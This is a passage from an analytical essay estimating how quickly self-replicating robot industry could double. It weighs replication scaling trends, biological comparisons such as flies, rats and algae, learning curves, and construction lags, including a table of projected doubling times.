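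Steel and lubricant make up about 98% of what an Autofac needs by weight. The other 2% includes electronics, wire and insulation, which are much harder to make than steel castings. One reader of the essay points out that weight is a poor measure of manufacturing effort. Another lists what a closed system would also have to produce, including circuit boards, chips, plastics, lubricants and furnace linings. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs after three years, which would need a billion sets of these parts from industries that may double far more slowly.

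The five weeks are therefore good evidence that machining can be fast, but weak evidence about a complete industrial base. Freitas and Merkle are more pessimistic about large machines. They plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed artificial systems, and found that replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass. On that trend, a 50 kg replicator would take about a year and a half to copy itself, and one 125 times lighter would be only 3.3 times faster. They conclude that machines a metre or more across would probably take months or years.

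The trend is weak evidence about machines because it comes mostly from organisms, and several of the artificial systems are only proposals. One is the NASA lunar factory, whose assumed copying time of a year is about a tenth of what the trend predicts. Freitas and Merkle note that replication time depends on how finished the inputs are. A small LEGO robot that assembled copies of itself from ready-made parts did so far faster than the trend predicts.

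### Flies, rats and algae

Living things show that complicated objects can multiply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar look for the fastest-multiplying organisms with brains, because self-copying machines would need fairly complex behaviour to build the rest of industry. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions.

Davidson and Hadshar treat these speeds as an upper limit for robots, but a fast organism is evidence only that its own speed is possible. Something else could be faster, and industry might not be able to match the organism.

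Flies and rats don't make steel or chips, and they eat food that other organisms made. A rat colony's doubling time doesn't include the field that grew its grain, much as a robot's payback time doesn't include the factory.

Algae are a better comparison in this respect, because they make their own food from sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved nutrients. The fastest double every couple of hours. But they can't produce electricity, form large rigid structures or send energy over long distances, as Binder points out, so they could not power an economy.

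Nanotechnology might combine the speed of cells with the abilities of machines. Binder thinks an industrial base built this way would still take weeks to double if it had to store electricity overnight and send it across a country, because very small machines would face the same physical limits on batteries and wires. If the machines used all their power where and when it was generated, the energy calculation would not rule out doubling in several days, though that doesn't mean anyone knows how to build them.

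### Faster growth through experience

Growth could also speed up as industry gained experience. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern known as a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs. The estimates range from one to ten for chemicals and two to ten for energy, with about three for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an exception, needing only a fifth of a doubling.

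Davidson and Hadshar found one estimate for robots. It covers a single doubling and comes from a source that published no raw data. They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and costs halved with each one, the next would take six months, then three, and so on. This sequence would fit infinitely many doublings into two years, so the doubling times can't keep halving indefinitely.

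Falling costs speed up growth less when there is a fixed construction lag. The table assumes that costs halve every three doublings and that, without a lag, industry would at first double once a year. It applies the lag equation at each stage.

| Doublings so far | Doubling time with no lag | With a six-month lag | With a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 15.7 months | 18.7 months |
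| 3 | 6 months | 9.4 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 6.0 months | 8.2 months |
| 9 | 1.5 months | 4.1 months | 6.0 months |
| 12 | 3 weeks | 3.0 months | 4.6 months |
| 15 | 11 days | 2.3 months | 3.7 months |

Fifteen doublings would take about four years without a lag, nearly eight with a six-month lag and over ten with a one-year lag. The figures with a lag are slightly too low because a plant that opens today uses resources its builders committed earlier, when costs were higher. Allowing for this would raise the 2.3 months to about 2.8.

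Davidson and Hadshar extend the learning curve until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That would allow about a billion times as many humanoid robots as companies have ever made, or 30 more doublings. In their middle case, the doubling time falls a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. With a construction lag of six months, the same thousandfold fall in costs would reduce the doubling time only to about a month.

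Experience would probably shorten construction too. If the lag fell in proportion to costs, the doubling time would fall as quickly as it would without a lag. But learning curves measure costs, so they give no direct evidence that construction times would fall as fast, and there are physical limits on how fast some steps, such as warming up a furnace lining, can be done.

Davidson and Hadshar also warn that other kinds of capital might improve more slowly than robots. Humanoid robots have many doublings ahead mainly because there are so few now. Power supply starts from a much larger base, so it would need only about nine doublings to reach 5% of the sunlight. If energy costs halved every three doublings, they would fall about eightfold over those nine doublings, not a thousandfold. If all costs fell eightfold, the doubling time would fall to about six weeks with no lag, or four months with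 a six-month lag.
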